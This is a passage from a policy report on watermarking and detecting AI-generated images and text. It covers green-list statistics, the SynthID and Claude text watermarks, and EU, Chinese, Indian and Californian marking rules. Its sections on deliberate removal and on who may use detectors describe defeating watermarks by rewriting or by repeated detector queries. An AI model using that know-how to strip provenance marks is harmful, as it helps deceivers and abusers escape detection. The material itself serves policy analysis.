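A provider can also keep a record of what its system produced, without altering the content. For images, it can store a fingerprint, which is a short code that software computes from the image's general appearance. Unlike the hash in C2PA, this code barely changes when someone compresses or resizes the image. When someone later submits a suspicious image, the provider computes that image's code and looks for a close match among the stored ones. For text, the provider can log the output itself.

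A match shows that the system produced something nearly identical, and possibly when. Nobody can strip the fingerprint from the file, because it is stored elsewhere. But a large enough edit to the file prevents a match, and so does deleting the record. Short text is a problem here too, since two people can easily write the same sentence.

Logging intrudes on privacy more than the other methods because it leaves the provider with an archive of what its users made. The code treats fingerprinting and logging as optional extras that can't replace other marks. Providers that use them may record only outputs, must delete records once they have served their purpose, and must let users control what gets logged. User control protects a novelist's drafts, for example, but presumably also allows someone making fake nudes to turn logging off.

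### The mathematics of a text watermark

A watermark for plain text has to be in the choice of words, because plain text has no pixels to alter and loses any metadata when someone copies and pastes it.

Researchers at the University of Maryland published an influential scheme for marking AI-generated text in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to randomly divide the model's vocabulary into a new green list and red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often.

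To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Let *T* be the number of tokens, *g* the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In text without the mark, about γ*T* tokens will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1 − γ)). The detector computes how many standard deviations the count lies above that:

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

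If half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65%, a 200-token text contains 130 green tokens on average, compared with 100 without the watermark. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z = 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2. A 50-token text contains 32.5 green tokens on average instead of 25, so z is only 7.5/3.5 ≈ 2.1.

| Length | Average z of marked text | Unmarked texts that score this high by chance | Marked texts that reach z = 4 |
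| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens | 2.1 | 1 in 60 | 2% |
| 200 tokens | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 | 59% |
| 400 tokens | 6.0 | 1 in a billion | 98% |

At 50 tokens, the provider must either accuse many innocent writers or miss nearly all marked text. Because z grows with the square root of *T*, a text must be four times as long to double z. A weaker mark needs far more text. If only 55% of the tokens are green, texts must be 1,600 tokens long, or about 1,200 words, to reach an average z of 4.

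Statistical watermarks are hard to detect in text that is predictable or short. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia", so there is no choice of words for the watermark to influence. Many harmful outputs are short. A message urging someone to hurt themselves, or a text from a fake bank, may be only 20 words long, which is too short for any statistical watermark to identify it reliably.

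### SynthID-Text and the Claude watermark

Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024 with a different method, SynthID-Text. The system draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each a random-looking score, computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and keeps the one with the higher score each time until one is left. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them. In what the designers call the non-distortionary setting, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys, because the key replaces the random draw that would otherwise have chosen the token.

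In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would use a version of this method to comply with EU law. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region, and users can't turn it off. It has since extended the mark to older models, but on six of them the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's efforts, by contrast, focused mainly on images and audio.

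*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text, it caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. At the same false positive rate, the green-list example above would catch about 98% at 200 tokens, so its 65% represents a strong mark. Google also offers a trained detector that may do better than the simple one in this test. Nobody outside Anthropic has published comparable figures for Claude.

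A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. CEPA, a think tank, cites a British Council estimate that English has roughly four second-language speakers for every native one, and AI can help them write it better. If a victim wrote a complaint in Polish and had Claude translate it, the detector would flag the text she submitted. An authority that treated the mark as a sign of a fake complaint would penalise her for using a translator.

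Anthropic states that the mark contains nothing about the user or the conversation. The published method doesn't encode such information, but Nemecek and colleagues explain that a company could give each customer a different key and identify a text's source by checking which key matches. Outsiders could not detect this by testing. Newer schemes can also hide a message in the text. In an evaluation of one of them, *Look It Up* (2026), an AI judge rated marked and unmarked texts as close in quality, so a reader would probably not notice the message. An independent audit of how providers create and assign their keys would show whether the marks can identify users.

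### The dispute over writing quality

Anthropic's announcement angered many users, and some cancelled their subscriptions. One critic, the technology writer John Gruber (2026), argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so any system that steers word choice for another purpose must sometimes pick a worse word. The argument works against green lists, the method Gruber described, because they change the probabilities the model assigns to words. It is weaker against the method Anthropic reports using, which only changes how the system uses those probabilities to pick words at random.

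The tests mostly support Anthropic's position on single answers. Google compared user ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses, almost 20 million in all, and found no significant difference, though it ran the test itself and published only the totals. Nemecek and colleagues had two models answer about 500 questions once with the watermark and twice without it, using a different random starting point for the second unwatermarked run. The watermarked answers differed from the unwatermarked ones no more than the two unwatermarked runs differed from each other. On 364 programming problems, one model did equally well with and without the watermark, while the other's share of correct solutions fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with it.

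The evidence of a drawback is stronger when people ask for several answers to the same request. Google acknowledges in its technical supplement, quoted in Keyvan's *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026), that marked responses to one prompt resemble each other more than unmarked ones do. Someone who keeps pressing "retry" to find a better ending for a story might notice the similarity. In a small test that Keyvan describes, four of five marked answers about a trip to the coast opened in almost the same way. Five answers are too few to prove much, and providers can reduce the effect by varying the random seed.

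All of this evidence concerns the method or Google's product, not Claude. Anthropic could resolve most of the dispute by releasing pairs of answers from the same model with the watermark on and off, which Nemecek and colleagues say would cost little to produce. They also want providers to disclose how strong the watermark is and how much output of each type goes unmarked because the text is too predictable. Researchers need the second figure to interpret a negative result.

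### The EU duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

The Act exempts three kinds of output from marking: the results of standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning, and the output of systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission's guidelines count spelling corrections, translations and blurred faces as minor changes. Replacing a face, altering the shape of someone's body or imitating a particular person's voice requires a mark, so the exceptions don't cover a tool that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

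The guidelines also exclude some outputs from the duty, including single words, image captions and source code. Nemecek and colleagues treat code as covered and regard its nearly undetectable watermark as a possible gap in compliance. Under the Commission's reading, providers don't have to mark code, so there is no such gap.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers that fail to comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Providers don't have to mark content their systems made before August 2026, so unmarked AI content from earlier years will keep circulating.

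About 190 organisations have signed the June 2026 code, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Its Commitment 1 asks for different marks on different kinds of output:

| Output | Required marks |
| --- | --- |
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and a watermark |
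| Free-form text longer than 200 tokens | A watermark |
| Very short text | No watermark |
| Output that can't leave a closed product, such as a car's navigation system | One layer, which can be metadata |

The two layers make up for each other's weaknesses. Anyone can read the metadata without the provider's help, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Signatories must also try to preserve metadata already in the files users upload. For example, if a camera signed the original picture, an AI editing tool shouldn't intentionally delete that record.

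The 200-token threshold is roughly 150 words. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed it with the major providers, and that Kalina Bontcheva, one of the code's co-chairs, expects watermarking to harm quality only in very short texts. The threshold also makes statistical sense, since even the strong mark in the worked example barely reaches z = 4 at 200 tokens. But it leaves out much ordinary conversation. The code doesn't require a watermark on a 60-word chatbot reply, even if that reply gives a teenager dangerous advice.

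Neither the Act nor the code sets a minimum detection rate. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) explains that text watermarks vary so much, and change so fast, that the Act's four standards are hard to turn into measurable tests. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their marks against internal ones. A regulator could run a better test by generating 500 images with each major service, sending them through popular messaging apps, and publishing the share that still have a readable mark. Researchers could run the same test if the services' terms allowed it.

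### Visible labels on deepfakes

A machine-readable mark does not inform viewers who never check for it. Article 50(4) therefore also requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include a realistic person who never existed, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not qualify.

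People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so an advertiser can't rely on the generator's hidden mark. Works that are clearly artistic or satirical may use a less intrusive notice. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with no extra time for older systems.

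The labelling duty in Article 50(4) doesn't cover many of the people who cause harm. It applies to deployers, and under the guidelines private users are not deployers, even when they post deepfakes on social media. A man who publishes a fake nude of his former partner may be committing a crime, but Article 50(4) doesn't require him to label the picture, so the only mark on it may be the one his generator added.

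### Platforms in China and India

Under the AI Act, platforms that only carry other people's content have no duty to check it for marks showing that it is AI-generated. The Commission encourages these platforms to preserve the marks and show them to users. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels for deceptive images, audio and video among the measures that the largest platforms can take against systemic risks, but doesn't require them to use such labels. China and India place stricter requirements on platforms.

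China acted early against unmarked AI images, and the European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking* mentioned its steps in 2023. China's current labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require hidden marks in a file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, visible labels. Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload. If they find a mark, they label the content as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

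India's amended information technology rules have applied since 20 February 2026. They cover realistic images, audio and video, but not text. Services that generate such content must label it visibly and add lasting metadata or a similar marker where technically feasible. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is AI-made, use technical means to check the answer, and label the content accordingly.

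| | EU | China | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden mark from the generator | Yes | Yes | Yes, where feasible |
| Visible label from the generator | Optional | For many kinds of content | Yes |
| Check on upload | Encouraged | Required | Required of large platforms |
| AI-written text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The Chinese and Indian approach has a clear advantage for the woman with the fake picture, because the platform has to look for a mark when someone uploads it, instead of waiting for her to discover it and find the right detector. The rules also apply when a private person posts the picture. But someone who wants to deceive will lie in the declaration, and once the metadata is gone, the platform has to guess from the content alone and will sometimes label a genuine video as AI-generated.

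Traceability can also reduce users' privacy. Under the Chinese measures, a provider may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep information about that user for at least six months. This could help to find someone who commissions a fake, but it also leaves a record of people with legitimate reasons to want an unlabelled image.

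### Unmarked systems and open-weight models

Marks help only if generators apply them. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) examined 50 widely used systems that can generate images, before the EU marking duty applied, and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. The duty should raise that share among established companies, but it will do less about services that already operate illegally. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), and a company willing to ignore that ban is unlikely to mark its images.

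Output from open-weight models is harder to mark reliably. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls every step between the model and the user, but anyone who runs a downloaded model controls those steps themselves and can switch off marking done by separate software. Signing metadata also requires a secret key, and a developer that included its key in the download would let anyone sign anything in its name. Developers can try to build a watermark into the model itself, but it may not survive if users retrain the model.

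EU marking rules only partly cover open-weight models. A company that turns such a model into an app is a provider and must mark the app's output, even if it releases the app as open source. A developer that releases only the model has no such duty, although the Commission encourages it to add marks that others can use. Under the code, it is enough for the documentation of open-source systems to advise users not to remove metadata marks. A hobbyist may therefore generate unmarked images at home without anyone breaking the marking rules.

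### Deliberate removal

People can also remove marks on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that completely rewriting a text removes its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can judge the quality of outputs and produce alternatives can remove any watermark that leaves quality intact. The effort this takes in practice varies widely. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool that claimed to remove the Claude watermark had received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

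Marks are most useful against people who don't think about them, such as a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate in a popular app and posts it. A professional fraudster will look for an unmarked system or try to remove the mark. This also skews counts of AI-made content that rely on marks. If a researcher finds marks on 3% of the images in a sample, and false alarms are rare, the true share is at least about 3% but could be many times higher, and the count will miss the most carefully planned abuse.

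Lawmakers can still restrict the sale and supply of tools that remove marks from AI-generated content. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat these marks, but the promise binds only them. China's measures prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting or forging a label, and from supplying tools or services to people who do.

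## Making detection tools available and usable

A mark helps people only if they have software that can read it. Anyone can read C2PA metadata, but reading a watermark usually requires a secret that the provider holds, either a key or the trained detector. Article 50(2) of the AI Act therefore requires outputs to be "detectable" as well as marked, and Commitments 2 to 4 of the June 2026 Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content set out what a provider should offer.

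In the code, "will" introduces a mandatory measure, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones. The mandatory measures bind only companies that sign. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 82 signatories of the section for providers in August 2026, out of roughly 190 organisations that have signed some part of the code. Providers that have not signed must also make their content detectable, but they can choose how.

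### What a provider has to offer

A detector can be a public specification from which anyone can build a tool, a program that people run on their own devices, or an online service. A public specification works well for signed metadata but is dangerous for a watermark with a secret key, because someone who has the key can work out the smallest change that removes the mark, and can also put the mark on human work (Hof, 2026, *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*). Most watermark detectors will therefore probably be online services, which keep the key on the provider's servers.

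To use an online detection service, the woman who found the fake nude picture has to send it to an AI company. Under the code, the company must keep the upload confidential, use it only for the check (with narrow exceptions, such as preventing abuse of the service) and delete it immediately afterwards. The code also encourages services to have the user's device send only a derivative of the picture that doesn't reveal what it shows.

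Because the company deletes the picture, she needs her own proof of the result. On request, the detector must give her a digitally signed record with at least a hash of the file, the detector's address or another identifier, and the time. If the detector later gives a different answer, she can still show what it reported that day. The hash matches only the exact file she submitted, so she must keep that file and not just a copy that a messaging app has compressed.

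Someone may also discover a picture years after it was made. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one works at least as well and still reads the older marks. If it shuts down its own detector without a replacement, for instance because it goes out of business, it must hand the detector to the market surveillance authorities. Victims would then depend on an authority to run the check.

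| Measure in the code | Status for signatories |
| --- | --- |
| A detector for every kind of mark the system applies | Mandatory |
| Free use | Mandatory, but providers with under a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is costly to run |
| Free use without any volume limit for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society | Mandatory |
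| Deletion of uploads, signed results, support for older marks | Mandatory |
| A statement of whether the result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else | Mandatory where technically feasible |
| Result screens that people with disabilities can use | Mandatory where EU accessibility law applies |
| Access for the general public to detectors for watermarks in free-form text | Optional for now |
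| Forensic detection | Optional |
| Detectors built into social networks and messaging apps | Encouraged |
| Teaching materials for the public | Encouraged |

### Four quality requirements without a number

The code defines each of the Act's four standards for marking and detection but attaches no minimum score to any of them.

*Effective* means that people can get a result and understand it. Providers may test this in user studies but don't have to. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, shows how a result can mislead. He used Google's AI tools to make a picture of Donald Trump and the politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Google's chatbot Gemini told him that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men, so someone who trusted that answer would believe in a meeting that never took place. The code's rule on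 results should give users some protection against this by ensuring that answers separate what the watermark showed from what the chatbot guessed.

*Reliable* means that the detector distinguishes the provider's own output from other content. Providers must measure error rates on unaltered content, and on samples that vary in length, size and subject. They must demonstrate "low error rates", but the code doesn't define "low", so a provider could use the term for a false positive rate of either 1% or 0.01%. For a newsroom that checks 10,000 genuine photographs a year, the first rate would produce 100 false alarms and the second would produce one.

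*Robust* means that detection still works, as far as technically feasible, after ordinary changes such as cropping, paraphrasing or filming off a screen. Providers must also test against deliberate attacks on the marks.

Providers assess these qualities across all their marks together, so a good overall result can hide a weak mark. Suppose a provider tests its detector on 1,000 of its own images, made up of 800 original files with intact metadata and 200 screenshots that retain only the watermark. The detector recognises all the originals and 140 of the screenshots. Its overall detection rate is 94%, but its rate for screenshots is only 70%. Someone who finds a picture on a social network probably has something closer to a screenshot than to an original file.

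Under Commitment 4, providers must test their detectors in realistic conditions before release and regularly afterwards. Market surveillance authorities can request access to the detector and documentation of how the provider complies. The commitments don't require providers to publish their error rates. Requiring publication wouldn't involve setting a single legal threshold, which would be hard to do for both large photographs and short texts. If every provider reported its misses and false alarms separately for originals, screenshots and crops, journalists would know how much to trust a result, and regulators could see which providers' detectors perform worse.

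### One image, many detectors

Under the code, providers must make their watermark detectors *interoperable*, meaning that detection works across different companies' systems, by 2 February 2027. Until then, fact-checkers have to upload an image by hand to each provider's system, according to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

Suppose a journalist receives a single image of unknown origin. She should first look for the earliest and largest copy, since every re-upload can strip metadata and weaken a watermark. She then opens the file in C2PA software. If it carries a valid signature from a generator, she may not need to check further. If it doesn't, she can use SynthID.com, which Google opened to everyone on 7 October 2026. According to Novak, the site recognises only content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. She can next try Meta's scanner, TikTok's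 preview site (which also covers other ByteDance products, such as the video editor CapCut), and finally the tools of any other provider she can think of.

Practical limits slow the journalist down. The European Broadcasting Union, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, surveyed the main tools at the end of the summer and found that TikTok's accepted images of up to 20 MB and Meta's accepted videos of up to 50 MB (EBU, 2026). OpenAI's tool checks images and audio but not video, so journalists have been trying it on screenshots from clips. Even if every detector comes back negative, the journalist can't tell whether the photograph is genuine.

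The code offers providers four routes out of this, and each must implement at least one:

- *A routing standard.* Detectors accept requests and return results in a common format. The journalist's software then sends the image to the relevant detectors and combines the answers.
- *A signpost.* The content carries a small mark that anyone can read and that states which detector to use. The secret watermark still supplies the proof. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the second draft would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video, whereas the final text made it one option.
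- *A shared detector.* Several providers run one tool that recognises the output of them all, and any other signatory, however small, must be able to join.
- *Another solution* that makes detection work across signatories about as well.

Combining detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If a real photograph passes through *k* detectors that err independently, each with a false positive rate *f*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If *f* is 1%, that chance is 12% for 13 detectors and 63% for 100. To keep the combined rate at 1% with 100 detectors, each would need a rate of about 0.01%. A signpost avoids most of the problem because it sends the image to only one detector, but people can presumably strip or forge a mark that everyone can read. A service could look for a signpost first and query the other detectors only if it finds none, using a stricter standard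 for a positive result.

Because each provider may pick its own route, the journalist could still face several systems in February. Open-weight models make the problem worse. Hof describes a hundred companies that each run the same open model and mark its output with their own keys, which creates a hundred separate detectors. He couldn't find a complete count of such companies but thinks there are probably hundreds. Companies that don't sign the code don't have to follow any of its four routes.

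### California's verification tool

California imposes a similar duty by statute. Its AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, originally required providers with more than a million monthly users or visitors to offer a free "AI detection tool". Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000), effective from 30 September, replaced that tool with a "disclosure verification tool" and removed the size threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

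| | EU code | California since 30 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must offer the tool | Providers that signed | Anyone who produces a generator open to the public in California, with a few exemptions |
| Content | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video |
| Price | Free, with a fee exception for small providers | Free |
| Permitted limits on access | Expert users only for free-form text | Reasonable limits to prevent malicious use |
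| Tool supplied by another company | Allowed | Allowed |

Removing the threshold brings in small services that make fake intimate images. A new exclusion also makes a positive result more informative, because the tool doesn't have to report content to which the provider's system made only a "minor modification". These modifications include cropping, sharpening and changing brightness, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A genuine photograph that someone brightened with an AI editor therefore needn't be reported as AI-altered.

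California protects personal information in detection results more than the EU code does. The EU code requires detectors to display additional information they find in a mark, subject to data protection law. In California, the tool generally may not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. A victim therefore couldn't use the tool to identify the person who made a picture, even if the mark contained that person's name.

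The Californian duty doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help someone check a suspicious letter or a page of medical advice. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that an early version of the bill did include text. TechInformed reported in August that the fine is $5,000 per violation and that each day counts as a new violation. A year without a tool would therefore lead to about $1.8 million in fines, which is a serious sum for a start-up but trivial for Google.

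### What tests of the tools have found

On 12 August 2026, ten days after the two laws began to apply, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS published an audit of 13 companies. They chose companies with enough traffic to fall under California's original threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs. Seven of the 13 didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector. In 243 tests, only one of the six available detectors identified every image from its own company's generator.

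The absence of some tools may have been legal in Europe at the time, because the grace period for older systems was still running. California had no such grace period. The perfect score should also be treated with some caution. If the auditors had spread the 243 tests evenly over six detectors, each would have faced about 40, and a detector that misses 7% of images would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 40 tests.

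Other testers found that the tools can miss images after ordinary changes. EBU describes a Reuters analysis in July in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. EBU itself saw Google's detector miss a Google image after someone photographed it from a screen. The code classifies both changes as ordinary processing. People also make such changes without meaning to deceive, for example when they crop out a caption before forwarding a picture.

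Detection tools can discredit real images as well as miss fake ones. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. Five cases don't establish a false positive rate, and a politician may not know whether a staff member or a phone app used AI to edit a photo. But even a prompt correction may come after people have stopped following the story.

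Public detection tools are less available for text than for images and audio. On 2 December, the day the grace period for older systems ended, EUobserver reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported in October that OpenAI would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU, and that the company's own tests showed editing could weaken the mark. But OpenAI's public verification page accepts only images and audio, so people can't use it to check a suspicious text.

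### Who should be able to use a detector

People who want to hide the origin of their content can also use a detector to check whether they have succeeded. Someone can alter a picture slightly, upload it to the detector, and repeat this until the result is negative. Suppose one light edit in 20 defeats the watermark. A person who edits the picture once and posts it has a 5% chance of escaping detection. With access to the detector, that person can keep trying until an edit works, which takes 20 attempts on average. A detector that displays a confidence score helps even more, because the score shows which edits are working.

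Paul Friedl criticises the code's approach to access in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026). A detection technology becomes easier to circumvent as more people can use it, a problem he calls the "detection dilemma". The code makes public access the default for images, video and audio, where he thinks people determined to deceive have the most to gain, and allows restrictions mainly for text. Friedl would prefer a regulator-led forum in which companies, platforms, researchers and others must take part and regularly reconsider who gets access. The code creates only a task force that signatories are encouraged to join.

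One argument for open detection tools is that the people who come across harmful content can use them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) records that in November 2025 Google's online detector was accessible only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers. The woman with the fake picture belongs to none of these groups, so she would have had to persuade a journalist to look at it. Software that runs on her own device would serve her best, because the picture would never leave the device. The code encourages companies to develop on-device detectors that work across providers. Open access also lets outsiders find faults that a provider has missed or not disclosed.

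For images, public access seems the better default, because casual abusers are unlikely to spend long testing edits and professionals can use an unmarked generator anyway. Friedl's objection is stronger for political deception, where someone might remove the mark from a mainstream generator's image and then present the negative result as proof that the image is real. Providers can reduce both risks by limiting the number of checks per person, giving the public a plain answer without a score, and stating on every negative result that it is not evidence of authenticity. The code encourages rate limits but forbids volume limits for journalists, researchers and the other groups with guaranteed access, so providers would have to keep attackers from getting those accounts.

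The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) let providers limit access to their detection tools only in response to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of their AI system. The rewritten law allows more restriction, since providers may now limit access to prevent malicious use of the tool. A company that doesn't want outsiders to examine its marks could interpret that wording too broadly.

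For free-form text, the code lets providers withhold watermark results from the public as long as those results are less reliable. Providers must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations. Text results are also easy to misread. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's mark also appears on text that the model only proofread.

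The compromise lets each provider decide how to verify experts and sets no deadline for an answer. A small victims' organisation might have to apply separately to dozens of companies. The compromise also favours accusers over the accused, since a university can run a student's essay through the detector but the student can't repeat the check. Anyone accused because of a detection result should at least receive the signed record, the detector's error rate for texts of that length, and an independent second check.

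### Detection without marks

None of these tools can recognise content that was never marked or has lost its mark. Forensic detectors are meant to fill this gap. Developers train them on large collections of real and AI-made material to pick up traces that generators leave behind. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, which the company offers to newsrooms and content moderators, looks for statistical patterns in each frame and then gives an overall probability that the video is AI-made. The EBU had mixed results with the demo.

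The code leaves forensic detection optional because its drafters judged the technology not yet mature enough to meet the Act's four quality requirements. Providers that offer it may restrict the results to verified experts, as they may with text watermarks.

Recent tests mostly support that judgement. *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (The New York Times, March 2026) found that many detectors quickly recognised a simple AI-made image but struggled with more complex ones. ChatGPT failed to recognise a fake it had created moments earlier. Many people will still ask a general chatbot, though it is a poor substitute for a trained detector.

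Detection tools can perform much worse in the field than their advertised accuracy suggests. The company AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy, measured on a public academic collection of real and AI-generated images. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sources, found that detection tools made errors on images from the 2026 Iran war. AI or Not's chief executive told NewsGuard that low image quality can contribute to false positives. War photographs are often blurred, compressed and taken in poor light. Even if the tool achieved its advertised accuracy on them, with the same error rate for real and fake images, it would wrongly flag 11 of every 1,000 real ones.

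WITNESS runs a rapid response service that sends suspected deepfakes from around the world to forensic experts. Its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases analysed produced no reliable result. The causes included poor-quality files and detectors whose training data didn't represent the people or languages in the recording. The failure rate is probably lower for everyday material, since local journalists and fact-checkers couldn't settle these cases themselves, but these are also the cases in which people most need an answer.

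Friedl accepts that forensic tools are currently unreliable and inferior to marks, but thinks the code dismisses them too early. These tools may be the only technical remedy when someone strips the mark or uses a system that never adds one. He argues that large providers know better than anyone what traces their models leave, and should share the work of building detectors.

It would be premature to require a public forensic detector, since many users would treat an 80% probability as conclusive. Lawmakers could instead require large providers to give qualified detector developers a varied set of unmarked outputs from each new model, and enough computing credit to generate more. Developers could then update their tools when a model is released rather than months later, and test them on the compressed, cropped and badly lit files that people submit. This would cost a provider little and reveal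 nothing about its watermark key.

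## Deciding whether an output is harmful

Even when a detector correctly identifies a picture or text as AI-made, a person or a program still has to decide whether it is harmful. Providers' systems produce far more output than people could review, so software makes most of these decisions.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a message to a gay colleague, and the reply insults the colleague with an anti-gay slur. The colleague receives the message and asks the same chatbot to help him write a complaint to their employer. The draft quotes the insult. Both outputs contain the slur, but the first is abuse and the second helps the colleague report that abuse.

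### From a rule to a decision

The provider starts by writing a rule. A ban on all slurs blocks both outputs. A ban on attacking people for their sexual orientation, with an exception for text that quotes an attack to report or condemn it, blocks only the first. But software that applies the second rule has to recognise a quotation and its purpose, which it can't do if it checks one sentence at a time.

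Next, the provider collects examples and pays people, called annotators, to label them under the rule. Annotators who see the quoted insult without the rest of the complaint will probably label it as abuse. The provider uses the labelled examples to train a classifier, or to test one that applies the written rule directly.

Most classifiers return a score, and the system blocks any output that scores above a threshold the provider chooses. Suppose the abusive message scores 0.92 and the complaint 0.74. A threshold of 0.7 blocks both. A threshold of 0.8 lets the complaint through, along with any veiled abuse that scores 0.75. The provider could send everything between 0.6 and 0.9 to human reviewers, but that costs money, exposes private conversations to strangers, and takes too long for a live chat.

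If the system wrongly blocks the complaint, the colleague needs a way to appeal. If the chatbot only replies "I can't help with that", he doesn't learn which rule it applied or whether a person can review the draft.

### Matching known images

Companies can skip most of these steps for images that someone has already judged. Organisations that fight child sexual abuse keep databases of fingerprints computed from images that trained analysts have confirmed as illegal, and companies check files on their services against these databases. StopNCII.org offers adults a similar service for intimate images. It computes the fingerprint on the person's own device, so participating platforms can block copies without receiving the original.

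A newly generated image matches nothing in a shared database of image fingerprints, so matching can't stop a generator from making a fake. It can catch a known abuse image that someone uploads for editing. Once a woman shown in a fake nude picture has submitted its fingerprint, matching can also stop other people from reposting the picture on participating platforms. If an analyst adds a lawful picture to the database by mistake, every company that uses the database will block that picture.

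### Trained classifiers and models that apply a written policy

New content requires a classifier. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a traditional classifier infers the rule from labelled examples instead of being given it directly, so changing the rule means retraining. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent open-weight classifier of this type, which scores users' requests and chatbots' replies in 14 fixed harm categories. Customers set the threshold based on how many false alarms their reviewers can handle.

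OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, publicly available to download since October 2025, instead takes a written policy and the content to be judged, and returns a decision with its reasoning. A provider could add the exception for quoted slurs by editing a sentence of the policy. Several developers released similar models in 2026. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that takes a plain-language question about a text or image and returns a single score. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that handles text and images in many languages, with a fast mode for filtering and a slower mode that explains its decisions.

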